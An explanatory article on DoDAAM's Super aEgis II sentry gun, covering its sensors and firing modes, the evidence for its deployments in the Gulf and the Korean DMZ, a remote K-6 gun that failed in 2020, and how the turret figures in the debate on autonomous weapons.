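# The Super aEgis II sentry gun and the BBC's 2015 report on it

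## What is the Super aEgis II, and what can it do?

The Super aEgis II is a gun turret made by the South Korean defence company DoDAAM. It combines a heavy machine gun with cameras and a computer, and it can find a person, follow them, take aim and fire without an operator. DoDAAM showed it in 2010 at Korea Robot World, a trade exhibition. New Atlas' *South Korea's autonomous robot gun turrets*, an early report from the show, described it as suited to the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip about 4 km wide between North and South Korea, and mentioned that DoDAAM was already exporting it. A BBC article by the journalist Simon Parkin, published in July 2015, is the source of several of the best-known statements about the turret.

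DoDAAM also made a smaller model, the aEgis. Army Guide's *aEgis Robot* lists it as a 25 kg mount for a rifle or a 7.62 mm machine gun, with a standard detection range of 2 km by day. The Super aEgis II is several times heavier and carries a much bigger gun.

Both are sentry guns, which are turrets that use sensors to detect and track targets and that the owner can set to fire with or without a human command. An ordinary remote weapon station is a simpler gun that an operator aims and fires from a distance, often from inside an armoured vehicle. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that sentry guns resemble the rapid-fire guns that warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles. Sentry guns, however, fire smaller rounds and usually target people. Of the 154 military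 systems in the survey that automated some part of targeting, 49 could attack without direct human involvement, and most of those were for stopping incoming projectiles. Sentry guns were the only type in the survey whose recognition software detected people.

Writers on autonomous weapons usually classify them by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it can fire by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it fires by itself without real-time supervision. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) uses these three categories, and the US military uses close equivalents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the American definitions depend on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, and little on the weapon's sophistication.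 A fairly simple turret can therefore count as fully autonomous, while an advanced missile counts as semi-autonomous because a human picked its target. States have not agreed on an international definition.

The Super aEgis II is hard to classify under this scheme because it has three firing modes, one for each category. Whether it is an autonomous weapon depends on the mode its owner has chosen.

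### From detection to firing

The turret first searches its surroundings, using a head that can turn continuously through a full circle and tilt from 20 degrees below the horizontal to 60 degrees above. A colour camera with a zoom lens covers the ground by day. A thermal camera, which forms its picture from heat, works in complete darkness. It has a wide field of view for searching and a narrow one for a closer look. The software can sharpen the image in fog, snow or rain.

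Software then checks the video for movement. StrategyPage (2011) reports that the software also distinguishes people from animals and vehicles. This is useful because guards no longer have to stare at screens for hours, and most of what moves in front of a border camera is an animal.

Once the turret has locked on to someone, it turns to keep them in the frame. To follow a person running at 5 metres a second across the line of fire, 100 metres away, it has to turn at about 3 degrees a second. Its slowest published turning speed is 60 degrees a second. The extra speed matters when the gun has to swing round to a second intruder or is mounted on a moving vehicle. DoDAAM sells a version on an unmanned ground vehicle under the name Athena.

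A laser range finder measures the distance to the target. The computer needs this distance because a bullet drops as it flies, so the barrel has to point above a distant target.

Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a speech interface that lets the turret question and warn a person it has detected before it fires. StrategyPage (2020) reports that the loudspeaker, which focuses sound into a beam, has a range of 3 km.

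The gun then fires, and a gyroscopic stabiliser steadies the camera and brings the barrel back on target after each recoil. In autonomous mode, the computer completes the whole sequence. In "slave mode", as Gizmodo's *South Korea’s Auto-Turret Can Kill a Man in the Dead of Night* calls it, a distant operator aims and fires. The turret connects to the control room by network cable or, optionally, by radio, and one operator can oversee several turrets. The ammunition also loads by remote control, so nobody has to stand next to the gun.

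### The published figures, and how far it can hit

Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* reproduces the manufacturer's specification, and Boulanin and Verbruggen take their technical drawing from DoDAAM's website. Together they give these figures:

| Feature | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Standard weapon | 12.7 mm machine gun |
| Optional weapons | 40 mm automatic grenade launcher, portable surface-to-air missile |
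| Detection of a person by day | 3 km |
| Detection of a person at night | 2.2 km |
| Rotation | Continuous, 360 degrees |
| Turning speed | 60 degrees a second (Army Guide: 90 sideways, 60 up and down) |
| Camera zoom | 30 times or 35 times |
| Weight without weapon | 120 kg, or "less than 140 kg" |

The same specification sheet gives two figures each for zoom and weight, which suggests that DoDAAM changed the design at some point and that somebody merged two versions of the brochure. The turret takes six seconds to make a full turn at 60 degrees a second and four seconds at 90, but neither this difference nor the ones in zoom and weight change what the machine can do.

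The detection ranges of 3 km and 2.2 km deserve more caution because the figures trace back to DoDAAM. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the turret can "supposedly" detect people at those distances. StrategyPage says that DoDAAM and the South Korean military successfully tested detection out to 3 km, but it gives no date, conditions or error rate. The same article also puts the turret's launch in 2015, five years after the actual launch.

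Detection range also differs from the distance at which the gun can hit someone, though press reports have often confused the two. Gizmodo wrote that the turret could lock on to and fire upon a person at 3 km, but that figure is the camera's detection range. The headline of Cleary's *New Machine Gun Kills from 2 Miles* makes the same mistake. The best guide to the gun's range is the M2, the standard American machine gun of the same calibre, which has a maximum effective range of 1,830 metres according to FAS. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* is more conservative and says that a 12.7 mm gun typically controls a zone 1 to 1.5 km deep.

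StrategyPage claims that the turret's sensors let it hit an individual at 2,000 metres with a first burst of four or five rounds, but the article cites no firing trial. That is possible if the person is standing still, but good sensors can help only so much against a moving target. A 12.7 mm bullet leaves the barrel at roughly 900 metres a second and slows down in flight, so it takes more than two seconds to cover 2 km, and someone walking moves about 3 metres in that time.

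If the effective range is about 1,830 metres, the turret can detect a person in daylight more than a kilometre before it can reliably hit them. Someone on foot would need around 14 minutes to cross that gap, which is plenty of time for a warning and for a human to look at the screen. At night the gap shrinks to under 400 metres. A bullet that misses stays dangerous well beyond the effective range, since the M2's maximum range is 6.8 km.

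### What the sensors can recognise

The target-recognition software that Boulanin and Verbruggen describe checks whether sensor data match stored templates of the targets it should look for. A template for a tank might use shape and height. Sentry guns detect people chiefly by patterns of heat and motion.

Heat and motion cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer, since both are warm and move, though they may be enough to distinguish a person from a deer. Under the law of war, attackers must tell combatants from civilians, which is the rule of distinction, and must spare fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that existing recognition systems could not detect civilians near the target or, with the reported exception of Samsung's SGR-A1, judge whether a person had surrendered. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, finds it hard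 to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of breaking these rules.

The matching is less reliable than advertised. New Atlas wrote that the turret could lock on to people in any weather, but Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a 2011 technical review which found that software of this type is reliable in good weather and against a plain background, and that false detections rise significantly in worse weather or busier scenes. Such a machine is therefore much better suited to an empty strip of ground beside a runway than to a street.

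These were the limits of the technology in 2017, when machine learning for target recognition was still experimental. Image recognition has improved enormously since then, and a newer turret could probably distinguish people by their clothing or what they carry. That would help, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because whether someone is a lawful target depends on what they are doing and whose side they are on, and often neither is visible in an image.

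Two reported capabilities would take DoDAAM's turret beyond detecting heat and motion. The turret is said to sense whether a person is carrying explosives under their outer clothing, and DoDAAM was reportedly working on a software update to tell friend from foe by the features of a uniform. Boulanin and Verbruggen repeat both claims, citing Parkin's BBC article, but cite no test of either.

The claim about detecting explosives is harder to believe. Army Guide lists the gun's sensors as cameras, a laser illuminator and a range finder, none of which detects chemicals. A thermal camera can sometimes show a thick object under a coat as a cool patch, which may be what the claim refers to. But the patch could equally be a water bottle or a folded map, and detecting one at a few metres is not evidence that the gun could do so at a kilometre. Recognising uniforms is more plausible technically. It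 would help to protect the owner's own troops, but would do little for civilians, who wear no uniform, or for an enemy soldier trying to surrender.

### The SGR-A1 and Sentry Tech

SIPRI's survey found only two other models of sentry gun: Samsung's SGR-A1, also South Korean, and Sentry Tech, from the Israeli company Rafael. Samsung completed its gun in 2006, and Rafael completed its own in 2007. The SGR-A1 was out of service by 2017.

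Sentry Tech uses separate equipment for the work that the Super aEgis II does in one housing. According to Defense Update's *Lethal Presence*, the guns stand in armoured towers along the Gaza border, and other sensors, on the ground and in the air, find the intruder. Guns within range then swing toward the target. An operator in a command centre, who can run several guns at once, checks the situation against the rules of engagement, and the gun fires only after approval. Controlling all of this from one room was the main advance, because observers used to lose their targets while passing them on to soldiers elsewhere who could shoot. Here too the press made the weapon sound more independent than it was. JTA's *Israel developing auto Gaza defenses* (2007) opened with automatic sensors "that would shoot anything" entering the border strip, then explained that a remote operator would authorise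 each attack. Defense Industry Daily reported that the system needed a human to activate and fire the gun, adding "for now".

The SGR-A1 is closer in design to DoDAAM's turret but has a lighter gun. Velez-Green (2015), in *The Foreign Policy Essay*, lists its low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, detection range of about two miles by day and one by night, and light machine gun that reaches 800 metres. Kumagai (2007), in *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone*, describes software that distinguishes people from animals and objects. The SGR-A1 could not identify combatants any better than the Super aEgis II can. Velez-Green writes that Samsung's engineers therefore programmed it to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy.

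Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the SGR-A1 and Sentry Tech could only alert an operator, who then took control, spoke to the intruder over the audio link and decided whether to shoot. The other accounts agree about Sentry Tech but conflict about the SGR-A1. Velez-Green collected several reports that the SGR-A1 could fire by itself, including a study for the US Office of Naval Research. Samsung denied this, and in 2010 a company spokesman said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Velez-Green concluded that outsiders could not be sure either way, since both Samsung and the South Korean government had strong reasons not to admit to such a function. DoDAAM, by contrast, openly lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" as a selling point in its specification for the Super aEgis II.

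## Why does it wait for a human before firing?

According to Parkin's BBC article, DoDAAM designed the Super aEgis II to fire by itself, and its customers asked for something more cautious. This account of the article comes from later works that cite it, chiefly Boulanin and Verbruggen. They write that DoDAAM originally meant the turret to carry out every step alone, from detecting a person to shooting. Prospective users feared that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DoDAAM revised it to include its three firing modes, which differ most in what happens when the operator does nothing:

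| Mode | The operator's part | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Enters a password to unlock the gun and gives a manual command to fire | The gun does not fire |
| Human on the loop | Watches and can override the turret | The gun fires |
| Human out of the loop | None in real time | The gun fires |

An operator might do nothing because they have fallen asleep or are busy with another turret. If the gun needs the operator's approval to fire (a human in the loop), that lapse can let an intruder through, but if the gun fires unless the operator stops it (a human on the loop), the lapse can kill someone the operator would have spared.

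The password limits who can fire the gun and makes an accidental shot less likely, while the manual command is the decision to shoot a particular person. Boulanin and Verbruggen do not specify how often the operator has to enter the password, which affects how much protection it gives. Entering it for every target would force a pause before each shot. If the operator entered it only once at the start of a shift, the gun would stay unlocked for hours and a single command would be enough to fire it.

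The other two sentry guns relied on a second person. The SGR-A1 reportedly needed at least an operator and a commander for each gun. Sentry Tech's operator acts only after a commander has verified the target, according to *Where to draw the line* (Slijper, 2017), a briefing for PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons.

DoDAAM also said that all its users had set the turret to human-in-the-loop mode. Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote of "current users" in November 2017, but they cite Parkin's article of July 2015, so the claim describes the customers of that year. It also rests only on DoDAAM's word. Nobody can tell the mode by looking at a turret, and a company that exports armed robots has good reason to present its customers as careful.

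### How good is the evidence for this story?

Two other works give similar accounts. Slijper writes that the turret needs manual input to shoot, although its designers did not initially include manual functions. In *Defending the Boundary* (2017), a legal study for the Geneva Academy, Maya Brehm writes that the original version could attack without human intervention, and that an operator now unlocks the gun because clients were concerned.

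Three studies from three organisations all cite Parkin's article, so they are not independent confirmation of it. If Parkin misunderstood an engineer, or the engineer gave a tidied-up history of the product, the same error would appear in all three. None of them names a customer who made the request.

Two earlier reports also show that some form of manual control existed more than four years before Parkin's article. On 7 December 2010 New Atlas, then called Gizmag, published a report from the Korea Robot World exhibition, where its writer had examined the turret in person. It said the turret could run in a fully autonomous mode or in "a manual mode for more human intervention". In April 2011 StrategyPage wrote that human operators controlled whether the gun could fire. These reports are hard to reconcile with Slijper's wording, unless "initially" refers to a version from before the exhibition.

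One possible explanation for the differing accounts is that DoDAAM made the change before it showed the turret in public. New Atlas mentioned exports to the United Arab Emirates, so the company already had a foreign customer who could have complained. The fully automatic original may have been a prototype.

Alternatively, the manual mode of 2010 may have been ordinary remote control, in which the operator aims and fires. Customers could later have asked for a lock on the automatic mode, so that the computer would search for targets and aim but could not shoot without a password and a command. The 2010 report does not mention a password, which fits this explanation, though a short article from a trade show could easily have left it out.

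The specification on Army Guide lists "Simple Switching to Manual Operation Mode on Emergency". That suggests the turret normally ran automatically, but the listing is undated, so it could describe the turret before or after DoDAAM added the safeguards. The sources do not show when DoDAAM added them or exactly what they were, though a dated operating manual probably would.

The basic claim that customers wanted a human to approve each shot is still quite believable. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that military personnel often distrust the safety and reliability of autonomous systems. These buyers also had a practical reason for caution, because they mostly wanted to guard air bases and similar sites, where a person in front of the gun is far more likely to be staff than an attacker.

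### What does confirmation cost in time?

Waiting for a human to confirm the target usually causes little delay, because the turret can detect a person well before it can hit them. It can detect someone up to 3 km away in daytime, and StrategyPage reports that the gun is effective out to 2,000 metres. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second would cover the 1,000 metres between those limits in 1,000 ÷ 1.4 = 714 seconds, or about 12 minutes. An operator who decides within that time does not delay the first useful shot.

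The margin is smaller at night and with faster intruders:

| Intruder | Time from 3 km to 2 km, by day | Time from 2.2 km to 2 km, at night |
|---|---|---|
| Walking at 1.4 m/s | 12 minutes | 2 minutes 23 seconds |
| Running at 5 m/s | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Driving at 60 km/h | 1 minute | 12 seconds |

Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to look at the screen, decide and enter the command. This is an assumption, but the real time would have to be several times longer to change the result for someone on foot by day. Of the six cases in the table, only the car at night gets within range before the operator has finished. It is then 1.7 km away and still needs about 100 seconds to reach the gun.

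Air defence allows much less time. Boulanin and Verbruggen give 6 seconds from detection to launch for the Rapier, a British anti-aircraft missile system. Active protection systems, which defend tanks against incoming missiles, have even less. One that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the attacker launched it from at least 400 metres away. No human can approve a shot that quickly, and all 17 active protection systems in the SIPRI survey work entirely by themselves once the crew has switched them on.

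Third Way's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons 101* says that a rule requiring someone to fire every autonomous weapon manually would not work for the Phalanx, a gun that protects ships from missiles. That is a strong argument for automatic fire against missiles, but it gives little support to using it against pedestrians.

Waiting could still be dangerous in some situations. If buildings or trees hide the approach, the turret may not detect an intruder until they are 200 metres away, and a runner covers that distance in 40 seconds. If ten people cross the fence together, one operator who spends 30 seconds checking each of them needs five minutes. An attacker who cuts the link to the control room may also disable a gun that needs permission from there. An owner who expected a massed attack might therefore prefer a human on the loop for a while, and accept a higher risk of shooting the wrong person.

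### Why do mistakes matter so much?

The case for waiting depends on how rare real attackers are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a turret raises 50 alerts a day and that an attacker causes one in 10,000 of them. The turret would raise 50 × 365 = 18,250 alerts a year, and attackers would cause about two. The rest would be caused by animals, maintenance workers, people who are lost and so on.

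Suppose the software correctly dismisses 99.9% of the harmless alerts, which would be impressive for a machine that relies mainly on heat and motion. If the turret fired on everything the software did not dismiss, it would still fire wrongly about 18 times a year, or roughly nine times for each real attacker. Some of the victims would be deer, but an air base would soon switch the gun off if it shot even one mechanic a year. To make wrong shootings rarer than correct ones, the software would have to be wrong on fewer than one in 10,000 harmless alerts.

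In theory, adding an operator helps a great deal. If the operator wrongly approves one in 100 of those 18 shots, the turret fires on something harmless about once every five or six years. The operator will also sometimes refuse to fire on a real attacker, and if that happens one time in 20, the gun lets through one attacker about every 11 years. Most owners would accept that trade, especially if they also have guards and a fence.

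This calculation assumes that the operator's mistakes are independent of the computer's, and they probably aren't. The operator looks at video from the same cameras, after the software has picked out a target. A worker carrying a long tool may look like a gunman to both. The more often the operator simply agrees with the software, the closer the result gets to the original 18 wrong shootings a year.

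### Can the human check fail?

Human judgement can fail, and the best-known example comes from air defence. On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Boulanin and Verbruggen recount that the ship's Aegis Combat System had correctly detected that the aircraft was climbing and sending signals on a civilian frequency. The crew were under stress and already believed they were facing a combat aircraft, so they misread the information and thought the plane was descending to attack.

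Boulanin and Verbruggen conclude that human supervision does not guarantee reliable use and can cause its own problems if the staff lack training or the display is too complex for an emergency. Third Way uses the same disaster to argue that human review would not guarantee better results.

The problem is wider than one crew's mistake. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, examines how people and machines worked together in four that were involved in failures. It argues that states have come to accept a smaller role for the operator in targeting decisions. If this is right, a weapon can officially have a human in the loop who contributes almost nothing, such as an operator who approves whatever the computer proposes.

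These are good reasons to doubt that a confirmation button is enough, but weaker reasons to remove it. The Aegis system tracked the airliner correctly, but deciding whether to shoot it down is a different task, and the case does not show what the system would have done without a crew. The operator of a sentry gun also usually has an easier job, because an intruder on foot is minutes away and the operator can zoom in, speak to them through the loudspeaker and see how they respond.

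The closest parallel to the Vincennes would be a night when the operator expects an attack. Months of alerts caused by deer are likely to make an operator dismiss the next one too quickly, but after a warning that infiltrators are coming, the same operator may mistake an ordinary worker for one of them. Training, a clear display, and a second person who has to agree before the gun fires would all help prevent this.

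### Can the owner remove the restriction?

The confirmation step is a setting, so the owner can probably have it changed. StrategyPage reported in 2020 that an operator normally verifies what the sensors have found before the gun fires, but that customers can ask for changes to most of the safety features so that the software controls the firing. StrategyPage is not the most reliable source on this turret, but its claim fits the three modes that Boulanin and Verbruggen describe, two of which let the gun fire without approval.

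DoDAAM may not have meant the restriction to last, either. Brehm, again relying on Parkin's article, reports that the company's engineers regarded the need for a human as temporary and were working to make the gun more automatic. Rafael seems to have had similar plans for Sentry Tech. Slijper cites a 2007 report in which sources at the company said it was developing a version that would not require human intervention.

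The Super aEgis II can fire without a human, but as of 2015, according to DoDAAM, its customers had chosen not to let it. That choice still has some value, because somebody has to decide to change the setting and can be held responsible for the results. The fear of mistakes that reportedly led customers to ask for safeguards also gives them a reason to leave the setting alone. Building a gun without an automatic mode would be a stronger safeguard, though perhaps not a permanent one, since adding automatic fire to a gun that already has motors, cameras and tracking software may take little more than new software.

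Newer guns use a similar arrangement. The US Marine Corps has selected the Bullfrog, a robotic 7.62 mm machine gun made by Allen Control Systems, mainly for shooting down drones. TechSpot reported in 2026 that it detects, identifies and tracks targets by itself, then presents them to an operator. According to the maker, the operator must give the command to fire. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers a kilometre in 36 seconds, so the Bullfrog's operators will have much less time than someone watching for intruders on foot, and will be more tempted to skip the confirmation.

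## Where has it been deployed, and has it fired on anyone?

The customers who reportedly wanted a human to approve each shot were probably in the Persian Gulf. Boulanin and Verbruggen name two foreign buyers, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and write that the turret protects air bases and some critical infrastructure there. They cite only Parkin's BBC article for this, and their map of countries with sentry guns marks both countries as "allegedly" using them.

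The evidence is better for the UAE than for Qatar. In December 2010, more than four years before Parkin's article, New Atlas mentioned exports to the UAE, so the claim does not depend on Parkin alone, though both writers may have got it from DoDAAM. The timing is a little odd because Boulanin and Verbruggen date the turret's completion to 2010, so any guns in the UAE by that December were either very early deliveries or trial units. StrategyPage (2011) repeated the UAE claim four months after New Atlas, and StrategyPage (2020) wrote more vaguely of "several Persian Gulf nations". None of these accounts mentions a contract, a price, a number of guns or an official from a buyer's government.

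Some guns probably went to the Gulf. A small company would take a real risk by inventing a military customer, and the story stayed much the same for a decade. But it is unclear how many the buyers took, or whether they still use them.

According to StrategyPage, the Korean Aeronautics Corporation founded DoDAAM in 2000, and the company made aircraft simulators before it moved into sentry guns. Little is on record about the turret after the mid-2010s. Boulanin and Verbruggen listed it as in use in 2017, and StrategyPage still described it as a current product in 2020.

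More recently, Sengupta reports in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE* that the two countries' armed forces signed a contract for an undisclosed number of Bullfrogs, a competing American gun, with training and maintenance included. They may still want DoDAAM's turret, since the Bullfrog is mainly for shooting down drones. But one of the Bullfrog's four versions carries a 12.7 mm machine gun, like the Super aEgis II, so the two could compete for some of the same work.

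### Is it on the border with North Korea?

DoDAAM developed the turret with the DMZ in mind, but sources contradict each other about whether it was ever deployed there. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the 1953 Armistice Agreement, which ended the fighting in the Korean War, prohibits weapons in the zone, "so these systems have never been fielded in the DMZ".

In 2011, StrategyPage reported that South Korea was installing unmanned guard towers along the DMZ with guns it called Super aEgis 2. In 2020 it added that South Korea's army had bought most of the turrets made, for use on the DMZ. New Atlas had "no word" of a deployment in 2010, and a later Army Technology article said that nobody had confirmed one. That article is undated but probably comes from around 2013, since it calls the Armistice 60 years old. It also described the Armistice as setting limits on weapons.

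The disagreement may be partly about geography. South Korea's army has guard posts inside the DMZ and a line of larger outposts along its southern edge. A turret at one of those outposts would guard the DMZ from outside, so a ban on weapons inside the zone would not apply.

Boulanin and Verbruggen claim that no sentry gun of any make was ever deployed in the Korean Demilitarized Zone (DMZ). They infer this from what the rules allow, but armies sometimes break rules. Their claim also seems to contradict the headline of a 2010 *Stars and Stripes* article, "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ", which they cite for details of the crew of Samsung's SGR-A1. The robots were probably SGR-A1s, given that citation, but the claim covers every make.

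StrategyPage's 2011 article says that the South Korean towers use a 5.56 mm machine gun with a maximum range of 900 metres, "although some are said to have 12.7mm machine-guns". The smaller calibre is wrong for the Super aEgis II but fits other South Korean sentry guns. Army Guide lists a 5.56 mm rifle as one of the weapons for DoDAAM's smaller aEgis, and the SGR-A1 carried a light machine gun. StrategyPage may have combined reports about two or three different sentry guns under one name.

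A full deployment would also have been a large purchase. StrategyPage estimates that 16 or 17 of Israel's Sentry Tech towers can cover the 51 km border with Gaza. At that spacing, the roughly 250 km DMZ would need around 80, and probably more because much of it is mountainous. An order that large would normally produce contract notices and budget documents, but StrategyPage cites none.

### The gun that failed on 3 May 2020

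On the morning of 3 May 2020, North Korean bullets hit a South Korean guard post inside the DMZ. The South Koreans tried to shoot back with a remotely fired K-6, a 12.7 mm machine gun, but it did not work. StrategyPage's most specific claim is that this weapon was a Super aEgis 2.

Ten days later the South Korean military released a detailed account, which the Asia Economy reporter Yang Nak-gyu set out minute by minute:

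| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:41 | Soldiers in the post notice flashes and feel bullets hit the outer wall |
| 7:45 | Everyone in the post is ready for combat |
| 7:51 | The deputy commander finds three bullet marks |
| 7:56 | The battalion commander orders the post to return fire |
| 8:01 to 8:04 | Soldiers try to fire the remote-controlled K-6, and it fails |
| 8:13 | On the regimental commander's order, soldiers fire 15 rounds from a K-3, a lighter machine gun |
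| 8:18 | On the division commander's order, soldiers fire 15 rounds from a K-6 by hand |

The cause was a broken firing pin, the metal rod that strikes the back of a cartridge to set it off. Soldiers tried three times to get the gun working. The English version of Yang's follow-up, *Three Unresolved Questions About the GP Shooting*, says instead that the barrel burst. That is less likely, since a barrel normally bursts when a round goes off inside it, and this gun fired nothing. Either way, the fault was in the machine gun, and better sensors or software would not have prevented it.

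The broken K-6 accounted for at most 12 minutes of the 32-minute delay between the first impact and the South Koreans' first shot, because nobody tried to use it until 20 minutes had passed.

Most of the earlier delay came from getting permission. The battalion commander was on his way to work when he received the report, and he gave the order 15 minutes after the first impact. South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff said that a battalion commander normally authorises heavy weapons such as the K-6, although the commander of a guard post may act first in an emergency. An operator watching a lone intruder might decide in half a minute, but firing at another country's guard post is a much bigger decision, and approving it can involve several officers and a phone call.

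The incident also showed a weakness of remote control. Yang recalls that in 2016 the military promoted its newly completed remote firing system for front-line posts as a way to keep soldiers alive and make their fire more accurate. When the pin broke, someone had to set up another K-6 and aim it by hand, the exposed work the system was supposed to remove.

### Was it DoDAAM's turret?

Yang calls the failed weapon a K-6 remote firing system but does not name a model or maker. StrategyPage's identification could be correct. The calibre matches, and DoDAAM designed its turret to guard fixed positions, whereas StrategyPage says other South Korean manufacturers built theirs for vehicles and ships.

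But other companies could mount a K-6 on a remote-controlled station too. Kim, Dominguez and Cazalet (2021) report that Hanwha Defense had developed one for the Marine Corps' amphibious vehicles, which would carry a K-6 and a 40 mm grenade launcher. SNT Dynamics' brochure *Guns & Artillery Systems* lists both the K-6 and a remote-controlled weapon station. Neither source connects its company to the guard post, but they show that a remotely fired K-6 could have come from several makers.

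StrategyPage also gets much of the rest of the incident wrong. Its article of 7 June says that South Korea had not explained the fault and might never explain it, and speculates that the sensors detected nobody to shoot at. The military had disclosed the broken firing pin more than three weeks earlier. The article describes all 30 South Korean rounds as small-calibre, when half came from a 12.7 mm gun. It puts the North Korean weapon more than four kilometres away, although both posts stood inside a strip about that wide.

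It also says that North Korea later admitted to an accident by inexperienced troops and expressed regret. United Nations Command (2020), the American-led body that supervises the Armistice on the southern side, reported on 26 May that North Korea had offered no formal response. Its investigators could not tell whether the shots were deliberate. It was the South Korean military that called them an accident, citing thick fog and a change of shift.

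StrategyPage gets so many checkable details wrong that its account alone is not enough to establish the model. It could still be right, and a procurement record or a photograph of the post would probably settle the question.

The incident undermines Boulanin and Verbruggen's legal argument. A remotely fired heavy machine gun, whoever built it, stood in a guard post inside the DMZ, and the military had announced in 2016, a year before their study came out, that such systems were complete. United Nations Command found that both sides had broken the Armistice by shooting, but its public summary contains no objection to the guns being there.

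Their conclusion could still be right even though the argument for it fails. The gun that failed may have been an ordinary remote weapon station rather than a sentry gun. Yang writes that soldiers could watch distant movements and fire from a control room, which fits both types. Remotely fired guns were therefore certainly in the DMZ by 2020, but there is no good evidence that any was a Super aEgis II.

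### The story about Iraq

Boulanin and Verbruggen mention an allegation that South Korea's army used Athena, the vehicle-mounted version, in combat in Iraq, but say very little public information exists about this. They cite Parkin's article and a Russian-language item on Army Guide from November 2005.

DoDAAM finished the Super aEgis II in 2010, five years after the 2005 item appeared and after South Korea had withdrawn its troops from Iraq in December 2008. Athena could therefore have been in Iraq only if an earlier version of it existed with a different turret.

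Some kind of South Korean remote-controlled gun does seem to have reached Iraq. *Armed Drones Rolling to Iraq*, a December 2004 post on Military.com, linked to pictures of South Korean soldiers using remote-controlled machine-gun turrets there, but did not name the maker. That date is also too early for a finished SGR-A1, though Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the army later tested that gun in Iraq and Afghanistan.

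DoDAAM's smaller aEgis may have been the gun in the pictures. Army Guide's undated entry for it carries the slogan "First Deployed Intelligence Combat Robot" and says that it "remotely fires upon demand". If the pictures do show the aEgis, later writers could easily have attached the story to its more famous successor. This is a guess, and the slogan doesn't say where the gun was deployed. Even if the guess is correct, soldiers could have used the gun in Iraq without shooting anyone, and the 2004 post mentions no shooting.

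### Has it shot anyone?

Neither StrategyPage nor Boulanin and Verbruggen report any case of the Super aEgis II hitting a person. StrategyPage wrote in 2020 that it was unclear whether the turret had ever done so in automatic mode. It mentioned "a few incidents" in which people entered the prohibited area around an exported gun, but not where these happened or how they ended. DoDAAM said in 2015 that all its users required human approval. If that was right, an automatic shooting would be surprising, but an operator could still have approved a shooting.

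StrategyPage says that most people who try to cross the DMZ are North Koreans seeking asylum in the South, and that those who hear a warning usually identify themselves or turn back. A gun that fired automatically at everyone it detected there would mostly hit people trying to defect to South Korea.

The lack of reported casualties is stronger evidence in Korea than in the Gulf that the gun has not shot anyone. After the guard post shooting in May 2020, United Nations Command sent investigators the next day and published its findings within about three weeks, although nobody had been hurt. If a sentry gun killed someone on the DMZ, an investigation and a North Korean protest would very likely follow. Air bases in Qatar and the UAE have no comparable outside observer, so either government could probably conceal the shooting of an intruder.

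## What is it used to show in the debate on autonomous weapons?

The Super aEgis II comes up in arguments about autonomous weapons because it can shoot people by itself but, as far as anyone has reported, has not done so. Writers reach different conclusions depending on whether they stress this ability or the lack of any reported use of it.

In 2017, 19 states and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wanted a pre-emptive ban on developing, making or using autonomous weapons. A ban is pre-emptive only if nobody has the weapons yet. Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded from their survey, which included all three sentry guns, that autonomy was already a reality in weapons. They did not use this to oppose a ban, but if they are right, a ban could require armies to give up or restrict weapons they already own, which is harder than agreeing not to build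 them.

Brehm (2017) writes in *Defending the Boundary* that armies have already deployed sentry guns that can choose and attack targets, including the Super aEgis II, but that none of these guns was attacking anyone without direct human intervention. Boulanin and Verbruggen partly agree. They suggest that "weaponized autonomous surveillance systems" would be a more accurate name for sentry guns as armies currently use them, but their appendix lists the same guns as having "autonomous engagement".

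Other weapons are better evidence than the Super aEgis II that autonomous weapons are already in use. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area and dives on radar installations, works entirely by itself after launch, and Israel has sold it to many countries. The turret is more relevant to the narrower question of whether weapons that pick out people by themselves already exist, and the answer to that depends on the definition.

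### What the gun can do, or how people use it

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts excessively harmful or indiscriminate weapons. A group of government experts (GGE) has drafted a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The definition in the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers a weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator".

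The definition uses the word "can", and the turret can do all of this in two of its three modes, so it probably counts as an autonomous weapon even while its owner has it set to wait for approval. But the draft does not mention selectable modes. An owner could reply that a gun locked behind a password cannot engage anyone without an operator, and that the definition should apply to the gun as configured. That reading is possible, but under it an army could turn an ordinary gun into an autonomous weapon and back by changing a setting, and outsiders would have almost no way to check.

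The draft's definition also covers weapons for which a human sets the target parameters. Brehm reports that the turret's operator can specify the area it searches, but doing so would not make the automatic modes any less autonomous under this definition. The draft, however, leaves room for states to exclude certain types of weapon later.

Other definitions depend on what the weapon does in practice. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry published in September, classifies a sentry gun as out-of-the-loop even though a commander can switch it off, because the gun selects and engages targets by itself once the commander has activated it. The entry does not name DoDAAM's turret.

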